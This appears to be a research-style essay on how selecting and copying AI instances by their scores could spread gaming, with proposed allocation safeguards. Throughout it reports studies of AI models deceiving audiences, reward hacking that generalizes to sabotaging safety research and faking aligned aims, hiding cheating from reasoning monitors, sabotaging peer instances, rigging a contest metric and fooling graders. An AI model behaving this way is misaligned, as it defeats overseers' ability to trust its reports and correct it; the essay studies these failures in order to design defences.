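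Having several judges discuss a case may not help much either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and those facts combined favored the better one. After discussion, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only one judge on a panel noticed that a chip would overheat, the others might well outvote it.

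### Training a model to win approval

Other experiments test what happens when approval determines how a model develops. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models became more successful, but they also became more deceptive:

| What the models competed for | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
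| Votes | 4.9% gain in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

This happened even when El and Zou explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. A coordinator therefore couldn't count on an honesty instruction in the system prompt to prevent exaggeration when exaggeration is rewarded.

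The largest figure, 188.6%, is a relative increase. If 2 in 100 posts contained disinformation before training, only about 6 in 100 would contain it afterwards.

The results also don't show how much of the gain came from deception, since the models may have become more persuasive in honest ways too. Deception's share of the gain strongly affects how fast it would spread in the coordinator's population. If deception gave an instance the full 7.5% advantage in copies, deceptive instances would go from 1% of the population to half in about 64 rounds, or a little over a year of weekly copying. If it accounted for only a tenth of that advantage, the same rise would take more than 600 rounds, or about 12 years.

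Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage safety research, though it had not been trained to do so.

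This resembles the correlated responses in livestock, where selecting for weight also changed chickens' appetite. Unlike breeders, though, the researchers could break the link between the two traits by changing how they presented the cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehavior.

The experiment also deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so it can't show how often a model would learn to cheat in ordinary training. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. If the coordinator interviews instances about their values, it might therefore miss a problem that would show up in their work.

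Punishing visible gaming can make gaming harder to see. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

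If the signs of cheating accurately reflected how much the model cheated, there would have been 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Cases that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A coordinator that counted suspicious words would have seen a huge improvement even though cheating had increased, but one that read the reasoning carefully could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the cases at the end.

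In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure made the model stop mentioning its cheating, but it doesn't show that the pressure made it cheat more. Google's run wasn't part of training any production model, so the size of the effect in a full-scale system could be quite different. Ofria's programs similarly evolved to hide their copying speed from his test.

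### Gaming without any copying

An instance can game an allocator without being trained to, because its instructions give it a reason to win. Anthropic gave three instances of the same model the job of rewriting a program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. With every model Anthropic tried, the instances began to sabotage one another. Most runs with two older models ended without a settlement or with one instance forcibly shutting out the others, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

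In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one run, the instance working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." The other two instances accepted the result and gave up their versions.

This instance didn't need to want compute or copies for their own sake, because winning the contest was a way to finish its task. It therefore seems doubtful that instances will be slow to start gaming wherever their tasks depend on what the allocator gives them, even though, unlike officials, they have no salary or career. The result also shows that a more cooperative model isn't necessarily safer to consult about scoring. Mythos 5 was better at making peace, but the terms included a measure that one side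 had chosen for its own benefit.

Agents can overload an allocator without trying to mislead it. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted. This is an extreme version of the influence activities that Milgrom and Roberts described.

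Gaming can also be collective. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together largely on fooling their grader.

Such cases are strong evidence that current AI systems can game a score on purpose, but weak evidence that repeated copying makes gaming more common. Selection during training, which the behavioral selection model describes, may also have contributed to this gaming. If so, instances could already tend to game scores before a coordinator copies any of them.

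### Testing all the steps together

None of these experiments with teams or training has a coordinator score separate instances, copy the winners with their memories and repeat the process. El and Zou's models learned from an audience's approval but weren't copied. Paliskara and colleagues' agents competed for compute but weren't copied for using it well. Systems that evolve code with language models do repeatedly score candidates and copy the winners, but they mostly select programs, using automatic tests. The coordinator would often have to judge an instance's account of its own work instead.

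A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have agents prove theorems in Lean but let the coordinator see only their written reports. Lean would provide an accurate measure of useful work to compare with the coordinator's scores. A tenth of the agents could start with a memory file that leads them to exaggerate, so that researchers could track which later agents inherit it.

Suppose a coordinator ran 200 agents and copied the top half after each round. If exaggerators left 1.2 descendants for every one left by an equally useful honest agent, their share would rise from 10% to about 41% in ten rounds. If researchers copied a random half in a second population, the exaggerators' share would stay at about 10% on average, typically varying by 6 or 7 percentage points by chance. In a third population, the researchers could refill the empty places from the original agents to test whether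 the increase depended on copying the winners.

If each round lasted an hour, the three populations would use 6,000 agent-hours. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had up to 28,700 agent-hours available, so an AI company could easily run the experiment. The experiment's main weakness would be that the researchers planted the exaggeration. They would need another population, without the planted memory files, to see whether exaggeration arises and spreads on its own.

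A small advantage would also be much harder to detect. If exaggerators started at 10% of the population and left 1.02 descendants for every one left by an honest agent, their share would reach just 12% after ten rounds, a change that could easily happen by chance. In a large population, the same advantage would bring them to half after about 111 rounds, or just over two years of weekly copying. A ten-round test could therefore miss an effect that mattered to a coordinator planning to run for decades.

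## Allocation rules that reward gaming less

A coordinator that suspects gaming could start by reducing the advantage of high scores. In the two-type example, honest instances score 1.00, gamers score 1.10, and gamers take about 48 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half. Dividing places in proportion to the square root of the score would increase this to about 96 rounds. The coordinator would have more time to find the flaws in its scoring, but real improvement would slow down just as much. Honest instances that score 1.08 would take about 57 rounds instead of 29 to grow from 10% to half of an otherwise ordinary population.

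### A minimum score followed by a lottery

The coordinator could also set a minimum score and draw lots among the instances that reach it. An instance with an absurdly high score, perhaps because of a logging fault, would then have no better chance than one that barely passed.

How much this slows gaming depends on the minimum. Suppose luck shifts each score up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the minimum never changes:

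| Honest instances that pass | Gamers that pass | Gamers' advantage per round | Rounds for gamers to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.38 | 14 |
| 60% | 77% | 1.29 | 18 |
| 90% | 96% | 1.07 | 68 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1.008 | About 600 |

A strict minimum spreads gaming faster than proportional shares do. The loosest minimum almost stops gaming from spreading, but an honest instance with a score of 1.08 would then get only 0.7% more places than an ordinary instance.

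Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that review panels can't accurately pick out the best proposals, so they should identify a group of good ones and let a lottery choose among them. Some research funders already do this. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants for its small research grants pass a quality check and enter the draw. Applications have risen by about 70% since the trial began, so a lottery may not reduce the total work of screening. The Academy says it needs more time to understand the effects on research.

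What the minimum measures also matters. Smaldino and colleagues simulated a lottery that excluded laboratories with high false positive rates, and found that it reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more errors. But a coordinator that applied the minimum to an inflated score instead of to rigor would get much less protection.

A lottery would also show the coordinator what extra compute achieves. Winners and losers differ only by chance before the compute is allocated, so if the winners then do clearly better work, the extra compute is probably the reason. HERC, a health economics group at the University of Oxford, describes a study that used a New Zealand grant lottery in this way. With only 88 people, the study couldn't establish whether funding affected later output, but a coordinator could compare thousands of instances.

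### Random deep checks

Instead of weakening selection, the coordinator could make gaming a losing strategy. Each round it would pick some instances at random, read their full logs, repeat their tests and give no copies to any that it caught gaming. If it catches a fraction *d* of all gamers each round, their fitness relative to honest instances is

1.10 × (1 − *d*).

This is below 1 when *d* is greater than 1 − 1 ÷ 1.10, or about 9.1%.

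The coordinator would have to inspect more than 9.1% of instances, because inspection won't expose every gamer. If it exposes 80% of the gamers examined, the coordinator needs to inspect about 11.4% of instances, or roughly 1,140 per round. If inspection also wrongly condemns 1% of honest instances each round, the coordinator has to catch more than 10% of gamers. Under a steeper allocation rule, where places depend on the fifth power of the score, it has to catch about 38%, so flatter shares would reduce the number of inspections needed.

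If the detection rate were barely above the required rate, the share of gamers would fall very slowly. If gamers made up half the population and the coordinator caught 10% of them per round, their share would take about 457 rounds to fall to 1%. If it caught 20% per round, this would take about 36 rounds.

If the coordinator shut down the whole lineage of any instance it caught gaming, it could inspect fewer instances. If it inspects 1% of instances and always recognizes gaming, a lineage of 100 gamers has a 63% chance of being eliminated each round. But mistakes would do more damage. If the coordinator wrongly judged 1% of the honest instances it inspected to be gaming, an honest lineage of 1,000 would have almost a 10% chance of being eliminated each round.

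Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added audits to the laboratory model in which careless methods spread. Auditors closed a laboratory if its false positive rate was in the worst third. Without audits, 0.2% of simulations avoided reaching the highest possible false positive rate. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised this share to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%. They estimated that auditing 1.94% of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year.

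These rates are far below 9.1%, but most of the benefit came from assuming that after an audit, the audited laboratory, its parent and its offspring all put more effort into their work. People who see a colleague's laboratory close might well do that. Copies of an AI instance would do so only if they learned about the audit and had a reason to care, so a coordinator shouldn't count on such a low rate. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that auditors could see a laboratory's true false positive rate. Adding random errors of about 20% to the auditors' counts made little difference, but random errors are less dangerous than errors that a laboratory can cause on purpose.

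The main weakness of checks is that they select for gaming that passes them, as Ofria's test did. Suppose a milder trick raises the score to 1.05 and the coordinator catches it only 3% of the time. Its relative fitness is 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, so it spreads even while the checks eliminate the cruder trick.

To find out how much gaming gets through, the coordinator could run a different set of checks and never use the results to decide which instances get copies. Selection wouldn't directly favor instances that pass these checks, so the results should stay informative for longer.

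### Scoring teams and final outcomes

A coordinator can remove the reward for some gaming by scoring each team as a whole. Suppose an instance can sabotage its four teammates, which adds 10 points to its own score and takes 5 from each of theirs. The instance gains if the coordinator scores instances separately, but the team's total falls by 10. Muir's hens became less violent under a similar rule. Team scoring also removes the reward for taking credit from a teammate, because doing so leaves the total unchanged.

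However, team scores obscure individual merit. If one member of a team of five improves its work by 10%, the team's total rises by only 2%. Suppose the coordinator forms teams of five at random and members don't affect each other's work. Selecting the best half of the teams then improves average usefulness only about 45% as fast as selecting the best half of the instances. The factor is one divided by the square root of the team size. Filling each team with copies of the same instance would remove this loss, but the copies would share blind spots, so they might miss each other's mistakes.

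Team scoring also shifts competition from individual instances to teams. A team can exaggerate its results or sabotage another team, and all its members benefit. An instance that reported a teammate's false claim would lower its own score, so the coordinator might hear about fewer problems.

Scoring final outcomes, such as working chips or delivered cargo, is a more direct remedy for exaggeration, because exaggerating in a report doesn't change whether a chip works. But outcomes arrive late. If a chip takes 26 weeks to build and test, the coordinator can complete only two rounds of selection a year instead of 52. If it kept allocating places by weekly reports in the meantime, gamers in the two-type example would grow from 1% of the population to about 11% before the first results arrived. The coordinator could then shut down the lineages whose chips had failed.

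Outcomes also depend on luck and on other instances' work. A good chip design may fail because of a manufacturing error, and the coordinator would blame the wrong lineage unless it investigated. Some research might produce results only after twenty years, which would be too late to help the coordinator allocate compute.

### Automated tests

Automated tests can give a quick answer without relying on anyone's judgment, which is why Harris recommends them for deciding which AIs reproduce.

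A test wouldn't have to determine the whole score. In the two-type example, gamers have a usefulness of 0.90, but the coordinator's judgment gives them 1.10. If a test that no instance can fool determines a fraction *w* of the score, gamers get

0.90*w* + 1.10(1 − *w*).

This is below the honest score of 1.00 when *w* is above one half. But it works only if the test covers the work that gamers neglect. For example, a speed test wouldn't lower the score of a chip designer that saved time by ignoring heat.

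Harris also suggests capping fitness. Without a cap, a new program could get so much compute that its successors outnumber all the reliable copies saved from earlier rounds. If most of those successors are useless, they could make up a large share of the population even while average fitness keeps rising. A cap would prevent this, but the coordinator would no longer favor better instances among those above the cap.

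Automated tests still leave room for gaming, as Harris acknowledges. The program that deleted its answer files gamed its test without having to persuade anyone. The coordinator should keep the test code where no instance can change it, as Lenat did with part of EURISKO, but this wouldn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A faulty test may be easier to fix than a judge's tendency to favor confident reports, because the coordinator can rewrite the test and run it again on every saved instance. The larger problem is that many jobs, such as choosing a line of research, have no reliable test.

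### Rewarding conduct as well as results

A test that rewards only finished tasks gives instances no reason to follow rules along the way. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant may have to decide whether to send a confidential document that a user urgently wants.

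In their introductory example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and conduct in the other 20%. In each round, all copies in a lineage face the same kind of round but must act before they know which kind it is. Copies that choose the rewarded action multiply, and the others leave no descendants.

A lineage that always chooses the task grows until the first conduct round, on average the fifth round, and then dies out. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some copies always survive. If each successful copy leaves two copies, the lineage grows by an average factor of about 1.21 per round, compared with 1.16 for a 90/10 split and 1.00 for an even split.

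This result depends on all copies facing the same kind of round. If the coordinator decided separately for each instance whether to reward the task or conduct, 80% of the copies that always chose the task would succeed each round, compared with 68% of those using the mixed strategy, so the lineage that always chose the task would take over. A coordinator that rewards conduct might therefore do better by checking the whole population in the same week than by spreading the same number of checks over many weeks. But a single mistaken check could then eliminate many useful lineages at once.

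Occasional rewards for conduct also produce only occasional good conduct. Most copies in the 80/20 lineage still break the rule. Selection favors lineages that never break a rule in a given kind of situation only if the coordinator never rewards breaking it there.

A fixed penalty for each violation wouldn't achieve this, because a big enough success could outweigh it. Brennan and colleagues find a similar weakness in agents that give the task and the rule fixed weights. These agents become almost certain to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable. An absolute ban avoids this problem, but it can do harm if it is mistaken. In the model, if the environment rewards the banned action 5% of the time, a lineage that never takes it dies out after an average of 20 rounds in that situation.

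An agent can also learn a rule from experience and later unlearn it. Suppose a lineage has gone through 1,000 rounds that rewarded following a rule in one kind of situation. In the main version of the model, about 1,000 rounds of task-only training would then make half of its copies break the rule. But an evaluator who watched one random copy per round would more likely than not see a violation within 37 rounds. Even before the task-only training, about one copy in 1,000 would break the rule, so a coordinator with 10,000 copies could expect about ten violations each time they all faced the situation.

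Agents that forget are even easier to corrupt. If each round moves an agent's behavior a tenth of the way toward the action that was just rewarded, seven task-only rounds reverse its behavior, however long it followed the rule before. Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Those that kept training on their whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 task-only rounds per situation, while comparable networks that trained only on their newest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after fewer than four. These networks were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

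Brennan and colleagues conclude that later training must either reward conduct too or leave the agent's behavior unchanged. A coordinator could undo instances' good conduct by training them further in a simulator that scores only speed. The model also assumes that the environment detects an agent's conduct accurately, and it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators. If the coordinator judged conduct from the instances' own reports, the instances could exaggerate their good conduct too.

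### Sharing compute without rewarding false claims

Instances can also mislead the coordinator about what they need. Data centers face the same problem when users compete for processors and memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule under which users gain nothing by lying about their needs.

An instance's dominant resource is the one it has the largest share of, and the rule makes these shares equal across instances. Suppose two instances share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes per task, and the other needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Under the rule, the first runs three tasks and uses two-thirds of the memory, while the second runs two tasks and uses two-thirds of the processors. If the second falsely claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, it still runs only two tasks.

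In a market where both instances start with equal resources and trade, the same lie would raise the second instance's share of the processors from 55% to 60%. But when both are honest, the market uses all the memory, while the rule leaves 4 gigabytes idle.

Ghodsi and colleagues also describe real users gaming other rules. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, so users ran loops that did nothing but make the machines look busy. A cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of work, map and reduce. When some users found that the map quota was low, they ran map work in the slots meant for reduce work.

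Dominant Resource Fairness stops false claims about need but not false claims of usefulness. A useless instance gets as large a dominant share as the most useful one if both can use that much. The coordinator could give important instances a larger weight, but then instances would have a reason to exaggerate their importance. An instance might also gain by creating helpers if the coordinator treated each helper as a separate user.

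### Separating copies from scores

The most direct way to stop selection from spreading gaming is to stop copying high scorers. A successful instance would get more compute for its current task, but every new instance would be copied from a vetted original. Unlike the random grants in the laboratory model, this rule still rewards success.

Suppose 1% of new instances develop a gaming habit that makes their scores 10% higher than other instances' scores. Each week, the coordinator adjusts each instance's compute in proportion to its score, and every four weeks it replaces all instances with fresh copies of the original. Gamers' share of the compute would rise from 1% to about 1.5% over the four weeks, then return to 1% at the replacement. If the coordinator instead copied high scorers along with their memories, gamers would have half the compute after about 48 weeks.

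Like any instances restored from an original, the replacements have to relearn what the previous instances had learned. Updating the original from successful instances would reduce this relearning but reintroduce selection.

The coordinator would have few updates to inspect, though. Inspecting each of 10,000 instances for one hour a week would take 520,000 hours a year. If the coordinator instead kept three originals and updated each one four times a year, it could spend more than 43,000 hours inspecting each update in the same total time.

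This rule wouldn't stop an instance from exaggerating on purpose to get more compute for its task, so the coordinator would still need checks. But those checks could be slower and more thorough, because an instance caught gaming after several weeks would have wasted some compute without leaving any copies.
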